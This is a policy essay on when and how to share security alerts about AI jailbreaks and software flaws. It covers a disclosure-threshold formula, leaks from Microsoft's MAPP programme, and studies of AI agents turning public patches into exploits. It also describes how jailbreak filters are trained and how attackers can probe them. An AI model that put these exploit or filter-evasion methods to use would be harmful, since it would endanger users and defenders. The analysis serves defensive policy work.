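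This calculation assumes that a patch exists and that hospitals will install it without knowing exactly what it repairs. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. That is much longer than the two weeks an average patch took, but each maintainer had many flaws to fix, and users still had to install the patches. More money for maintainers and a fixed date for giving outsiders the details would help defenders use the delay.

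## Does a warning help attackers more than defenders?

The harm a warning does depends largely on whether attackers already know the method. Swire sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and defenders. Adding the chance that attackers already know the method turns these cases into a rule for deciding when to share a warning.

Call that chance *q*. If attackers know the method, a warning averts harm *G*, because defenders protect themselves sooner. If they don't, the warning adds harm *L*, because some attackers learn the method from it. The expected benefit is *qG* and the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*L*, so the warning pays when

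*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

Moving the *q* terms to one side gives

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning about Heron would avert $10 million of damage (*G*) if attackers already know the jailbreak and cause $30 million (*L*) if they don't. The threshold is 30 / (10 + 30), or 0.75, so Larkfield should publish only if it is more than 75% sure that attackers have the jailbreak. The threshold depends on the wording of the alert. If omitting the exact input reduced *G* to $8 million and *L* to $2 million, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

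The formula assumes that either all attackers know about an attack or none do. But a spy agency may have a jailbreak that thousands of fraudsters have never seen. A warning would then protect people from the agency but also reveal the jailbreak to the fraudsters.

### How fast defenders repair their systems

An attacker who learns a method from an alert still needs time to build something that works, and defenders use that time to install the fix. Suppose the alert and the fix come out on the same day, and the share of systems still without the fix after *t* days is exp(−*t*/20). Half the systems have the fix after two weeks. An exploit that is ready on day 1 works on 95% of systems, while one that is ready on day 30 works on 22%.

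That difference raises the threshold. If the $30 million in the Heron example was based on an exploit on day 30, an exploit on day 1 would reach more than four times as many systems. *L* would rise to about $128 million and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.93.

Two weeks is optimistic. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If repairs followed the same kind of curve with that median, 99% of systems would still be vulnerable on day 1 and 79% on day 30. Attacking on day 1 instead of day 30 would then gain an attacker much less than under the two-week assumption, because most systems would still be vulnerable on day 30.

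The difference between hosted and open-weight AI models is even larger. The table compares the cases, with an invented repair date for the hosted model and an assumption that 40% of open-weight copies never get the fix.

| Share still unrepaired | Day 1 | Day 30 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, half patched in two weeks | 95% | 22% | Almost none |
| Software, half patched in 87 days | 99% | 79% | 5% |
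| Hosted model, repaired on day 14 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Open-weight model, 40% never repaired | 97% | 53% | 40% |

A short delay removes most of the danger for the hosted model, so Larkfield has a good reason to wait until day 14 but little reason to wait longer. Waiting helps less with the open-weight model, because a large group stays exposed however long the sender waits.

### Choosing a deadline

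The threat of publication can make a company fix a flaw sooner. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this as a contest between a software vendor and a public body such as CERT/CC. The public body decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. A vendor left alone usually patches later than would be best for society.

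Suppose Larkfield would take 60 days to repair Heron without pressure, but could do it in 25. A 90-day deadline would not speed up the repair. A 30-day deadline would get it done a month sooner, and customers would have the fix by the time the jailbreak was published. A 10-day deadline would leave customers exposed to a published jailbreak for at least 15 days. Arora and his colleagues found that the best policy is generally to shorten the protected period to put pressure on the vendor, and that the patch and the disclosure then sometimes come out together.

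They also found that more time doesn't always produce better patches. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching a feature off, the public body can set a shorter deadline. But the shorter deadline can leave society worse off, because users who have no such option face attacks sooner.

The model depends on a vendor that can respond to pressure, and volunteers who maintain open-source software may have no more hours to give.

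*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who chooses whether to look for unknown flaws. In this model, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when searching takes the hacker little effort. This fits the threshold formula, because a hacker who can search easily is more likely to find the flaw anyway, which raises *q*. If AI makes searching easier, it strengthens the case for disclosure in this respect, even though it also helps attackers turn a disclosure into an exploit.

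### Why AI may differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages, holding back the largest version at first. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version to show that withholding it was pointless. One of them complained that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

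Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that both sides had borrowed too freely from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. But many harmful uses of AI exploit people's habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals impersonated a chief executive on the telephone with an artificial voice, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a company can't easily tell its staff to stop.

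Detection may not solve the problem. A bank could try to pick out artificial voices, but it might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes accuse real customers. Attackers can also practise getting past a published detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and found that after removing the articles a detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

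Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that the attackers who benefit from a publication are those of intermediate skill, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Experts may be able to work the method out alone, and people with no skill can't use it. Ready-made code extends the zone to less skilled people. They therefore warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, such as states, who may have the knowledge already. Some defenders may also learn little from a publication, because a large technology company with many AI researchers may be more likely than any attacker to make the discovery itself.

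When estimating *q*, Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the chance that another team will soon publish the same thing. Researchers sometimes cite that chance to argue that publishing does no harm, but every team could use the same excuse, so Shevlane and Dafoe would ask what rule the whole field should follow. A company with evidence that criminals already have a jailbreak is in a different position, because no rule for researchers would take the jailbreak away from the criminals.

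They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of open science. They were also writing about research papers, while many alerts concern problems that look more like software flaws. If Larkfield can block a jailbreak for all its users, that is a fairly good technical remedy. There is no comparable remedy for a cheap way to imitate any voice, so a warning about it would mostly have to persuade people to change how they check who is calling.

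### How often two people find the same flaw

The chance that somebody else has found a flaw is one guide to *q*. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American think tank, obtained data on 207 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016 for flaws unknown to the software makers, and checked how many of the flaws had since become public. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, reports that 5.7% became public within a year and 40% over the whole period, and that the average life of an exploit was 6.9 years.

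Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among 2,679 records of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Of these flaws, 340 (12.7%) were reported by at least two separate finders. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicate reports came within a month of the first report.

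The first version of the second study, published in July 2017, counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated and some repeat reports from the same person. A revision that October removed them. Other errors would make the rate too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and records are incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credited only one.

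A warning is worth issuing only if *G* is more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times *L*, so the required ratio of *G* to *L* differs greatly across these rates.

| Flaws studied | Share found by someone else | *G* must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, within 90 days | 0.87% | 114 times *L* |
| RAND, within a year | 5.7% | 17 times *L* |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | 7 times *L* |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times *L* |
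| RAND, within 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times *L* |

CyberScoop reported the rates for different periods in the RAND study. If those rates applied to AI flaws, almost no warning should go public before the flaw is fixed. The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's group kept its discoveries secret and was probably looking for flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports, which meant many people were looking in the same places.

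Neither study had data on what attackers knew. Clary points out that the RAND data show how often a flaw became public, but the worry is that a foreign spy agency will find it and keep it secret. The agency might also steal the exploit without finding the flaw. Some practitioners doubted the long lifetimes. Exodus is a firm that supplies unknown flaws to customers including law enforcement. Brown, a specialist there, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average lifetime was closer to one year.

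Both studies are also nine years old. Anyone with an account can now ask an AI model to search for flaws, and people who use the same few models may well find the same flaws. Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often than flaws in well-defended software, because they are so easy to look for. Once a company sees an attack in its own logs, *q* is 1 and the company no longer needs a general rediscovery rate.

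### Attacks after full and limited disclosure

The best field evidence on the effects of publication comes from ordinary software. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on flaws that had gone through full disclosure with attacks on flaws that finders had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a firm's network and record signs of an attack, at 960 firms. The data came from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's class summary of the paper.

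Attacks after full disclosure started and ended sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In their article for LSE, the two researchers take the earlier end as a sign that publicity made defenders act faster.

A hundred attacks in the first week could do more harm than a hundred spread over three months, because fewer systems have been repaired that early. The study counted attacks, not losses, so its results don't show which policy caused firms greater losses. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them. If those who published immediately tended to find flaws that were easier to exploit, some of the difference would be due to the flaws themselves rather than how they were disclosed.

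Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately pick periods when security staff are overloaded. This result is worrying in 2026, when AI tools are finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. It suggests that senders should spread out alerts that aren't urgent, even if each would be harmless by itself.

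### Exploits built by AI

In 2007 an attacker who read about a flaw usually needed skill and time to exploit it. RAND found that most of the exploits in its collection took less than a month to build, according to Threatpost's *zero days have staying power*. The builders had no published description or patch to help them, because no one else knew about the flaws.

In 2024, Kang and colleagues gave AI agents published descriptions of 15 security flaws. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5 and ordinary scanning tools exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%. This drop is close to a direct measure of how much a description helps an attacker, though the sample was tiny and the models are now far behind the best.

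Three experiments from 2026 are larger. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and phones. The AI received only the published fix for each flaw and had to make the unrepaired version fail. It succeeded with 56, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64. However, crashing a system is only a step towards taking control of it.

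*FORGE* (2026) tested an AI on 603 published flaws. The AI triggered 409 of them, went further in 328 of those, and took full control in 33. Software generated the target applications for the test, so real systems might have been harder to attack.

Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, used AI models that anyone can buy access to and turned public fixes for Linux flaws into working exploits for real phones. Given fixes for 152 flaws, the models reproduced 38 of the flaws on Android and produced 17 exploits that gave an ordinary app full control despite Android's normal defences. Of 14 trials on Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 succeeded.

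| Experiment | Starting point | Success | Time and cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 2024 | 15 published descriptions | 87% exploited | |
| Pu and colleagues, February 2026 | 100 Linux fixes | 56% triggered | 19 minutes and $4 on average |
| *FORGE*, June 2026 | 603 published flaws | 68% at least triggered | $1.50 on average |
| Shehada and Qian, November 2026 | 152 Linux fixes | 11% fully exploited | Median of 14.3 hours and $321 when successful |

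The percentages measure different things, so the fall from 87% to 11% doesn't mean that AI got worse. Taking full control of a modern phone is much harder than the other goals. The $321 also leaves out what Shehada and Qian spent on failed attempts. An attacker who wanted to exploit one particular flaw would usually fail, but one who would accept any way into a phone could run the process on every new fix.

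Defenders were much slower. For the exploited flaws, a public Linux fix took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones. That median covers only eight combinations of flaw and phone and excludes those still unpatched. Nearly two-thirds of the Pixel software releases that Shehada and Qian checked came out with at least one of the flaws, although it was already public. An exploit on day 1 therefore no longer looks far-fetched, at least for flaws with a public fix.

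Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Google's Android security bulletins during the study. Attackers could read the fixes for the others, but phone makers and users had no prominent warning that those fixes mattered. When a fix is already public and turning it into an exploit costs a few hundred dollars, a warning adds little for attackers and may prompt defenders to act sooner. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers could run the same kind of test to identify the fixes Android needs most urgently.

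One developer's experience suggests that even a vague warning could now help more attackers than it used to. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes the open-source developer, who used AI agents to find a flaw before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The programmer Simon Willison comments in the same post that existing open-source embargoes can't cope with this.

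AI raises both sides of the formula. It makes attackers more likely to have found the flaw already, which increases *q*. It also lets them use a new alert before defenders have repaired much, which increases *L* and so the threshold. The first effect is probably larger for a flaw whose fix is public, but the second may be larger for a dangerous capability that few people have thought to look for.

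### How soon real attacks begin

Google's security researchers calculate the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at about −7 days, which means that the first known attack came about a week before the patch on average.

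This average could be negative even if most attacks came after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after each was patched and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, for example, the average would also be −7 days. The fall since 2018 could therefore reflect faster use of published patches, more attacks on secret flaws, or both. When attackers act before a patch exists, they already know the method, so a warning is likely to help defenders.

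The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws.

In July, the security firm VulnCheck reached a more reassuring result, finding that attackers had used just 1% of the flaws discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher said that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But in an August letter, more than 100 companies, many of which sell security products or AI, warned that the time left to strengthen defences was running out, though they offered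 no measurements (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*).

The figures from Rapid7 and VulnCheck can both be right, because Rapid7 looked only at flaws that attackers used. Suppose AI tools find 10,000 flaws and attackers use only 100 of them. If the 71% applied here too, attackers would start using about 71 of those in the first week. Publishing the other 9,900 would do little harm. But defenders couldn't tell in advance which 71 needed a fix that week, so an alert identifying the flaws under attack is much more useful to them than another long list.

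### Measuring this for AI models

None of these studies covered jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, so for many AI alerts *q* is still a guess. Companies that host models could estimate it better, because they may keep records of users' prompts. When Larkfield learns of a new jailbreak, it can search its logs for earlier uses. If it did this for 200 jailbreaks and found that attackers had already used 60 of them, *q* for that kind of alert would be at least 0.3. It could be higher, because the search would miss attackers who had reworded the jailbreak or used it only on a rival's model.

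Measuring *L* requires comparing similar alerts. For low-risk jailbreaks, a group of companies could choose at random whether to publish each alert on the day of the repair or 30 days later, then count attempts to use each jailbreak across all their models. This would avoid the main weakness in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, where the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them. The companies could estimate *G* by recording which customers acted on an alert and how many of the others were attacked.

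Researchers could not ethically publish a method for making a biological weapon to see who used it. Evidence on *q* would have to come from intelligence agencies, or from asking separate teams of testers to look for the same capability without telling them how. Open-weight models are also hard to study because their developers have no logs to search. Sites that host the models could at least count how many people download a repaired version and how many still download the old one.

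## Do trusted groups leak?

Attackers learn nothing from an alert that goes only to defenders, as long as nobody in the group passes it on. AI companies have exchanged alerts for too short a time, and too privately, for outsiders to know how often they leak, but software makers have a longer record. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security firms in many countries details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the fixes come out. Microsoft has investigated suspected leaks from the program at least three times.

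### What MAPP members receive

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month. By 2008 attackers could quickly work out a flaw from its fix, and antivirus firms had to race to work it out first. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) explained that early details from Microsoft let the firms have their protections ready when the fix appeared. This helps a hospital that tests every fix for a week before installing it, because its antivirus software can block attacks in the meantime.

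In 2012 members received a technical description of each flaw, steps for recognising files or network traffic that would trigger it, and the traces an attack would leave. They also received *proof-of-concept* code, which triggers the flaw without doing anything malicious. Security firms use this code to test their detectors, but an attacker could develop it into an exploit.

MAPP had 65 members in 2010, according to Microsoft (2010). The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) found that it had about 100 by 2025, including at least 19 Chinese companies. Most members learned of a flaw 24 hours before the fix was released, and a smaller group learned of it up to two weeks before.

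### The 2012 leak

In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match information Microsoft had shared with MAPP members.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised a piece of handwritten data in the code as coming from the original report. Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak* reported that the code also contained a Microsoft case number, which suggested that the copy had passed through Microsoft.

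In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security firm, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement, as Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update*. Microsoft wouldn't say how it had identified DPTech or what the firm had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore don't know whether DPTech posted the exploit code, sold it or lost control of it.

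### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

A researcher from a Vietnamese company broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released the first fix.

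Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes attacks to two Chinese state groups and, with moderate confidence, to a third group based in China. Beijing denied involvement. Hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal (2025).

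Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes Dustin Childs, who works for a programme that buys reports of flaws. He was sure that someone had leaked the details, partly because the attackers' exploit also got past the fix that came out the next day. It also quotes Satnam Narang, of the security firm Tenable, who noted that another researcher had reproduced the exploit with help from Google's Gemini, so the attackers might have worked it out without a leak.

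The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. Members with two weeks' notice hold details of unreleased fixes for about half of every month, so an attack on a random day would have a roughly even chance of falling in that period. Three groups attacking just before the fix is harder to attribute to chance. But the contest had shown seven weeks earlier that SharePoint had a serious weakness, which gave attackers a reason to look for it.

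| Case | What is established | What is suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2012 | Public code appeared to match MAPP material, and Microsoft found that DPTech had broken its agreement | Exactly how the code became public |
| Exchange (Microsoft's email server), 2021 | Microsoft blamed a worldwide hacking campaign on a Chinese espionage group | At least two Chinese members leaked details of the flaws |
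| SharePoint, 2025 | Attacks began after MAPP notices and before the fix | A member passed the details on |

In August 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson said there were "multiple working theories" about how the SharePoint attackers had learned of the flaws. Microsoft has not published a finding that establishes how they did. AI will make similar cases even harder to judge, because attackers who can find flaws with a model would have less need of a leak. Dudley (2026) reported for ProPublica that Anthropic's Mythos found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint in April 2026 alone.

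In July 2025, without waiting for proof of a leak, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. It said these members would get only a general description, at the same time as the fix. Its current rules give them the description six hours before the fix, but still no code. Members without a reporting duty can get 24 hours' notice, or five days if they have a strong record. Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies as partners.

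### When the law requires a recipient to pass an alert on

A company that has signed a non-disclosure agreement must still hand over an alert if a government legally demands it. Unless the agreement allows for this, the company has to break either the law or its promise.

Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarizes the rule as covering companies that discover, or hear about, flaws in their own products, though press accounts often describe it as a duty on anyone who finds a flaw. On Mok's reading, a Chinese antivirus firm that learned of a SharePoint flaw through MAPP might not have to report it.

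The firm might have other reasons to do so. According to The Wire China, 12 of the 19 Chinese members also supported a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of those 12 belonged to a tier whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year.

The stated purpose of China's rule is to get flaws repaired promptly and help users protect themselves. The rule also forbids exploiting flaws in ways that endanger networks or selling them illegally, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*. Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found, which are more valuable to a spy agency.

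Critics think the Chinese state uses the reports for hacking. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, found that the intelligence service can see the flaws companies report. Microsoft recorded more Chinese attacks on previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect. That fits the criticism but doesn't prove the reports caused the increase.

In 2017, before the rule, the security company Recorded Future concluded that China's intelligence service probably assessed serious flaws for its own use before publishing them. China's database listed one Microsoft Office flaw 57 days after the American database did, and a Chinese group was exploiting the flaw during the delay. American agencies also keep some flaws secret, but no US law requires software companies to report every flaw they find to those agencies.

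The best-known penalty involved Alibaba. In late 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs worldwide use to record their activity. Alibaba told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald reported that the ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that it is risky to tell only the people who can fix a flaw.

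The 48-hour limit also shows why Microsoft shortened its notice. A firm covered by the rule that hears about a flaw six hours before the fix is released can wait until the fix is public and still report on time. With two weeks' notice, it would have to report the flaw while every user was still exposed.

China's reporting rule can affect American companies through their Chinese subsidiaries. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* warns that a subsidiary may have two days to report a flaw to China but need an American export licence to share it. Foreign reporting laws could therefore still apply to the Frontier Model Forum's alerts, even though its six members are all American.

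### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Spectre and Meltdown were processor design flaws that could let one program read passwords and other data belonging to another. Researchers reported them to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon also knew before the public did. The Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba did too, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018), as did Huawei, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018).

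The companies kept the flaws from the public for about six months. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that public signs had been appearing since November. Programmers had to develop part of the Linux fix in the open, and outsiders worked out much of the problem from it, so the early release doesn't show that anyone broke a promise of secrecy.

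Most of the US government learned about the flaws when the public did. IBM was the only company that told the Senate committee it had contacted the government beforehand, though Arm's witness said at the hearing that Arm had done so too. Intel had planned to brief officials before 9 January, but the flaws became public earlier than expected, before it had done so. Most companies told a House committee that non-disclosure agreements had prevented them from telling the government, according to PubKGroup.

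Manion, who worked at CERT/CC, also heard companies say that warning governments would be unfair, since governments are both customers and regulators. A company that tells the US government has to decide whether to tell the French, Japanese and Chinese governments too. Microsoft does give some governments five days' notice, but that would have been a day too late in this case.

Senators were angry that Chinese companies had known first. HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government* reports that Alibaba called the suggestion that it had told Beijing "speculative and baseless", and that security experts said there was no evidence of misuse. The embargo came before China's reporting rule, under which Lenovo might now have to report such flaws within 48 hours because it sells computers that contain the affected chips.

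### How the risk grows with the group

If each member of a group has an independent 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% for six members, 17% for eighteen and 63% for a hundred. These figures come from the formula for the unilateralist's curse.

MAPP's record gives a rough check on the 1% figure. If the programme averaged about 80 members from 2008 to 2025, a 1% rate would have produced about 14 leaks over those 1,360 member-years. Microsoft has established one. Including the suspected leaks by two members in 2021 and one in 2025 brings the total to four, or about 0.3% a year for each member. At that rate, a group of a hundred would have a 26% chance of a leak each year. The true rate could be much higher, because a member that helps a spy agency may never get caught.

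CERT/CC handled tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, and Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organisations it had told in confidence. Five leaks in 20,000 cases, for example, would be one in 4,000. Many of those cases probably involved a minor flaw and few recipients, so an alert about a valuable AI jailbreak could be more likely to leak.

Members' risks of leaking are linked, because one law can affect every member in a country and one spy agency may be trying to hack them all. If 19 members each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 17%. If the only risk were a 1% chance of a government order that made all 19 leak together, the chance would be 1%. Counting members as separate risks can therefore overstate the chance of a leak when they share the same weakness.

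Some members are also more likely to leak than others. If 95 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and five each have a 10% chance, the group has a 46% chance of at least one leak. Removing 50 of the safest members would lower it only to 44%, but removing the five riskiest would lower it to 9%. Choosing members carefully can therefore reduce the risk much more than shrinking the group, provided that the organisers can tell which members are risky.

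### Which safeguards help

Vetting can miss those members. MAPP applicants must show that they can protect Microsoft's data, declare any duty to report flaws, and stay out of the business of making hacking tools. One Chinese member was nevertheless a subsidiary of Qi An Xin, which owned 13% of i-Soon, a company that carried out hacking. Vetting also can't rule out a future government order or a break-in at an honest firm.

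The 2012 leak showed how marked copies can help trace a leak, although nobody had marked that code on purpose. A sender can give each member a slightly different version. Seven harmless details with two possible forms each make 128 versions, enough for every member of MAPP. If Larkfield marked copies of a jailbreak this way and one appeared online, it would know whose copy it was, but not whether that company had leaked it or had it stolen. A leaker could also reword the jailbreak, or use the underlying idea without copying anything.

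Shorter notice gives attackers less time before the fix, even if nobody has identified the leaker, but it also gives honest firms less time to build protections. Microsoft's restriction on code reduces the danger further, but people in China who rely on the firms it affects may get weaker protection. Cary called the change "fantastic". Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, still saw value in keeping Chinese members because the United States can learn from their participation what China can do.

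Expulsion comes only after a leak has done damage. The threat of it should deter a firm that earns money from being a MAPP partner, but a firm under government pressure may fear its own government more. DPTech's expulsion in 2012 didn't prevent the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025. Of these safeguards, giving partners shorter notice and less detail seems the most dependable, because it limits the harm even when the sender doesn't know who will leak.

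### Measuring the true leak rate

Microsoft could publish how many alerts it sends, how many firms receive each one, and how many leak investigations it opens and closes. Those figures would replace guesses about member-years, but they would still miss leaks that nobody detects.

Decoys could catch some leaks. Microsoft could invent a flaw, describe it to only one member, and run a server that records any attempt to exploit it. Nobody could discover an invented flaw independently, so an attempt would be strong evidence of a leak. If 1% of decoys led to a recorded attempt, 300 decoys would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Members would need to agree to such tests in advance, since decoys would waste some of their time.

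A patient spy agency might save what it learned for important targets and never touch the decoy server. To check for this kind of leak, Microsoft could choose at random which real flaws to share five days before the fix and which to share six hours before. If attacks before the fix were clearly more common among the flaws it shared earlier, members were probably leaking. Only a few of the many flaws MAPP handles each year are attacked before a fix, so the comparison might take years.

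## Can an alert protect people without its dangerous details?

A leak does little harm if the alert contains nothing an attacker can use. TLP labels limit who may read an alert, but they don't change what a reader could do with it. Senders who don't fully trust their recipients therefore need to know how much detail they can leave out before the alert stops protecting people.

### What each part of an alert gives away

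Suppose Larkfield wants to warn other companies about the Heron jailbreak. It could send several things.

| What Larkfield sends | What recipients can do with it | What an attacker could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Find accounts or addresses that took part in the attack | Almost nothing about the jailbreak |
| Detection rule | Flag inputs that match a pattern | Whatever the pattern describes, sometimes most of the method |
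| Patch | Repair the flaw | Where the flaw is, and often enough to build an exploit |
| Trained filter | Block the jailbreak and similar inputs | Little by reading it, more by testing it repeatedly |
| Test set | Check whether a system has the flaw | Everything if it contains jailbreaks, less if it only tests a model's knowledge |
| Full examples | Reproduce the attack and train a defence | Everything |

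Indicators help only until the attackers change their accounts. Detection rules and patches can stay useful for longer, but attackers can study them too.

A trained filter is a separate AI model that checks users' prompts, and sometimes the answers, for content to block. It stores what it has learned across a huge number of numerical settings, so nobody can open the file and read the jailbreaks it was trained to block. If one company could train a filter for others to use, most of those others would never need the full examples that Frontier Model Forum members now exchange.

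### Training a filter from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how few examples a defender needs. The researchers used six known types of jailbreak, ranging from requests written in code to conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. They gave the defence a few successful attacks of each type, then tested it on new attacks of the same types, followed by variants it had never seen, such as a request in a different code. Each round of attacks used a new set of 100 harmful requests.

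One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each type. They added harmless prompts from real users and built five kinds of defence for three AI models, including GPT-4o.

The best defence was a retrained filter. After one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of the unfamiliar variants by 93.6%, while refusing hardly any more harmless requests than before. Rules that matched patterns in the text also did well on similar attacks, but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

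Without the imitations, about 12% of all test attacks got past the retrained filter, compared with 1.3% when it had the full 1,000 imitations for each type.

Larkfield might therefore need to send only one example instead of 1,000, which would save effort but not make the alert much safer. An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and can have a language model write imitations too. It would be safer for Larkfield to keep the example, use it to train the filter, and send only the filter. But this depends on the type of filter. One of the five defences stored the jailbreaks and looked up the most similar ones for each new prompt, so sending that filter would also send the jailbreaks.

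These were early results. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting a jailbreak until it worked. They assumed that the company would notice successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they warned that a quick response may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

### How later filters have done

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, was using in a commercial product by 2026. Sangfor's staff write a description of each new threat and collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when done by hand.

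Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on jailbreaks they had reproduced from three published attacks, to check that it hadn't simply learned Sangfor's own examples. Its scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The system handles only single requests and replies, so these results are little evidence of how well it would catch jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation.

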